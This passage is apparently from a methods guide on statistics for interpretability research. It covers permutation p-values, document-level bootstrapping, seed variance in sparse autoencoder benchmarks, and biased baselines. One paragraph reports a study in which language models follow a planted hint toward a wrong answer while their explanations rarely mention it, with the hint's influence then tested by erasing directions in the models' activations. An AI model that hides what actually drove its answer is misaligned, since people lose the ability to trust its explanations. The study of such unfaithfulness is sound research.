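p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The 1 counts the real score itself. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be one more draw from the same distribution, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The smallest possible p is the probability of ranking first, 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 null runs and 0.0099 with 100.

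Suppose the invented team repeats its audit on 20 random networks, training a new SAE and computing new token means for each. On three of them, the SAE explains at least 55% of what the token leaves unexplained, so p = (3 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.19. The team can still claim that its SAE captures context, but it has no good evidence that this is due to the network's training. Random layers also mix information from earlier tokens into each activation.

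Testing many layers makes a lucky result more likely. With 12 layers and a threshold of 0.05, a standard correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null runs. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one needs fewer runs, because it gives a single p-value for the whole search.

The p-value depends only on how the tool's score ranks among the null scores, so a small p-value can come with a small effect, and the researcher has to report the difference in scores as well. Suppose 100 null runs all score between 0.448 and 0.452, and the tool scores 0.455. No null run reaches the tool's score, so p is 0.0099, but the tool's advantage is at most 0.007. With 1,000 null runs in the same range, p would fall to 0.001, but the advantage would still be at most 0.007.

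A result can also be significant against one null and mostly disappear against another. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the models still used the hint while explaining their answers, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations that identified the option named in the hint, erased that direction, and measured the effect on the explanation.

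In the model with the largest effect, erasing this direction had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with the covariance of real activations. The interval for the difference excluded zero with all three random seeds. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so only 24% to 39% was specific to the hint. Comparing with random directions alone would not have shown this, because random directions aren't fitted.

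Eftekharizadeh decided in advance to accept a result only if the control reproduced less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, but such a rule limits the size of the rival explanation, which a p-value doesn't do. Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each erasure changed the activation, since erasing two directions of equal length can remove very different amounts. In the one model that passed the test, the edits were unequal in size, so its result is weaker evidence than the pass suggests.

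### Resample documents instead of tokens

Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their reconstruction errors tend to be similar. A thousand tokens from one document therefore tell a researcher less about other documents than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents would. If every document has n tokens and the errors of two tokens in the same document have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

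1 + (n − 1)c

Even a small correlation of 0.02 makes the factor about 11 when each document has 500 tokens. A test set of 100 such documents has 50,000 tokens but only as much information as about 4,550 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.3 times the one calculated by treating the tokens as independent.

Accounting for related observations can widen intervals by different amounts, as two studies outside interpretability show. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests search methods with several queries per document, and estimates that treating the queries as independent would overstate the sample size about threefold. This would make its intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research ideas, grouping related comparisons widened the intervals by only 11% to 27%, and the most common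 ranking stayed the same.

A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the old one. For 500 documents, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 documents at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Every token of a drawn document comes with it.
2. Recompute the mean activation, the tool's score, the control's score and the difference on this set.
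3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. For each quantity, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The tool and the control must use the same draws. An unusually difficult document tends to lower both scores, so the difference varies less than either score. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026), a study of how language models represent the structure of a text, recomputes its score and baselines together on every draw. The invented team might report 0.75 for the SAE (0.72 to 0.78), 0.45 for the token mean (0.42 to 0.48) and 0.30 for the difference (0.29 to 0.31). A reader given only the first two intervals would think the difference much less certain than it is.

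Duplicated documents can distort the controls. If the team computed the token means from the resampled documents, an activation's own copy could enter its group mean and make the baseline look too good, so the token means should come from separate documents. A shuffle could also pair an activation with its own copy. The team can avoid this by computing the shuffled error from the average squared lengths and the two means, which requires no pairing.

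The right unit to resample can be something other than a document. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests explainer models on 6,000 answers about only 20 secret words, each hidden in a different model. The paper therefore also resamples by word, keeping each word's 300 answers together, and in a stricter version resamples words and prompts at the same time. Running the same prompt again doesn't add to the sample. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) averages repeated random interventions on the same input before computing its main score, and doesn't count the repetitions as new prompts.

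The bootstrap can fail if a few documents dominate the result. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, tested 95% intervals from a document bootstrap on artificial data. The intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time, but substantially less often when rare documents had a large influence. The same could easily happen with FVE, since a few very large activations can supply most of the variance. A simple check is to remove the most influential documents and see how much the score changes.

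### Variation between training runs

Resampling documents doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researcher retrained the tool. Suvorikova and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty. They trained five SAEs from different seeds on a tiny language model and found that the SAEs' features matched less well on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 0.026, with a standard error of 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seeds. More documents would have reduced only the smaller error. On three larger models, with ten seeds each, every interval for the difference included zero.

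The tests themselves add noise. In a 2026 audit of *SAEBench*, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of these runs, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

to be reliably different at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the 2.78 allows for having only five runs from which to estimate s.

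| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Changing a fact by editing features | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Disabling one probe but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last test, a difference has to be nearly as large as the score itself before it means anything.

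*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a gap of 0.03 between the interpretability scores of trained and soft-frozen SAEs, based on a single run of each. In Chanin's runs with the same number of features, s was about 0.010, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The gap is only about twice that, so the trained SAEs' advantage may well be noise, although this is a rough guide because the two papers' tests aren't identical.

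Chanin then asked whether the tests could separate similar SAEs, and trained four variants that differed in one training setting, each from three seeds, scoring them at nine checkpoints. The variation in each score was split into shares due to the variant, the seed and the checkpoint. The variant's share was above 20% for only 7 of 34 metrics. Pure noise would produce a share above 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Another 12 metrics gave weak evidence of a difference, and the other 15 gave none.

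For probing with one feature, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. A different variant won with each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained every variant once would have picked a winner mostly by luck.

The audit doesn't prove that the other 27 metrics are useless. The four variants may be about equally good at what those metrics measure, in which case no test could separate them. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the metrics agreed much better on the ranking. The estimates also come from three seeds and one language model.

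Explained variance, squared error and cosine similarity were among the seven that passed, and they ranked the variants in the same order for every seed. Noise is therefore a smaller problem for reconstruction scores than for tests of what the features mean, but even a stable score needs a baseline. In another of Chanin's tests, a trained SAE scored 0.858 on probing with five features, while a random SAE with the same average number of active features scored 0.744. If guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE achieved 68% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing.

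It also helps to run a test on something that should get a perfect score. Chanin built an SAE from the true features of an artificial dataset. This SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a test that removes misleading associations from a probe, so a high score on that test can't be good evidence of quality. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends such checks for interpretability methods generally, for instance on small transformers built to run a known algorithm.

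The same paper recommends that authors publish their datasets, thresholds, interventions and code so that others can recompute the statistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends reporting how closely training runs agree and analyzing the inputs that the tool reconstructs poorly. That analysis is particularly useful when an average score of 0.75 combines nearly perfect reconstructions of common phrases with poor ones of the passages a researcher cares about.

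### Errors that favour the tool or the control

Some common mistakes make a tool look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

| Error | What happens to the numbers | How the tool looks |
|---|---|---|
| The mean comes from another dataset | The variance in the FVE formula is too large | Too good |
| Shuffling leaves near-duplicates paired | The shuffled score is too high | Too generic |
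| The null input is unlike anything in the tool's training | The control's score is too low | Too good |
| The control has had too little training | The control's score is too low | Too good |
| Both scores are close to the maximum | The difference is too small | Too weak |

Suppose the team in the invented audit had used another corpus's mean, and the squared distance between that mean and the correct one was half the variance. The SAE's FVE would have risen from 0.75 to 0.83, and the token baseline's from 0.45 to 0.63. The adjusted score would still have been 55%, because it equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's error to the baseline's, and the variance cancels out. This is a good reason to report the adjusted score, provided both FVEs use the same mean.

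Web text often contains near-duplicates. If 10% of the shuffled pairs were near-duplicates, the shuffled FVE would be 0.9 × (−0.60) + 0.1 × 0.75, or about −0.47, and the half-gap would fall from 0.675 to 0.61. Near-duplicates between the training and test sets increase the half-gap instead, because they raise the matched score. The team should remove both kinds before computing any scores.

A null input can score badly because its format is unfamiliar, as the complete input text did with one NLA's reconstructor. Training a second copy of the tool on the null input is a better control than trying several null inputs, but it takes more compute. Researchers did this when they tested brain-signal translators on noise. The copy needs as much training as the original, or it could score badly because it is undertrained.

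The last error is to compare scores only by subtraction. If the control, a text classifier, scores 0.97 and a probe scores 0.99, the difference is 0.02, but the probe has removed two thirds of the remaining shortfall. A rise from 0.60 to 0.62 is the same difference but removes only 5% of the shortfall. The adjusted score shows this contrast but also magnifies noise. With the control at 0.97, a random change of 0.01 in the probe's score moves the adjusted score by 0.33. A harder test set avoids both problems.
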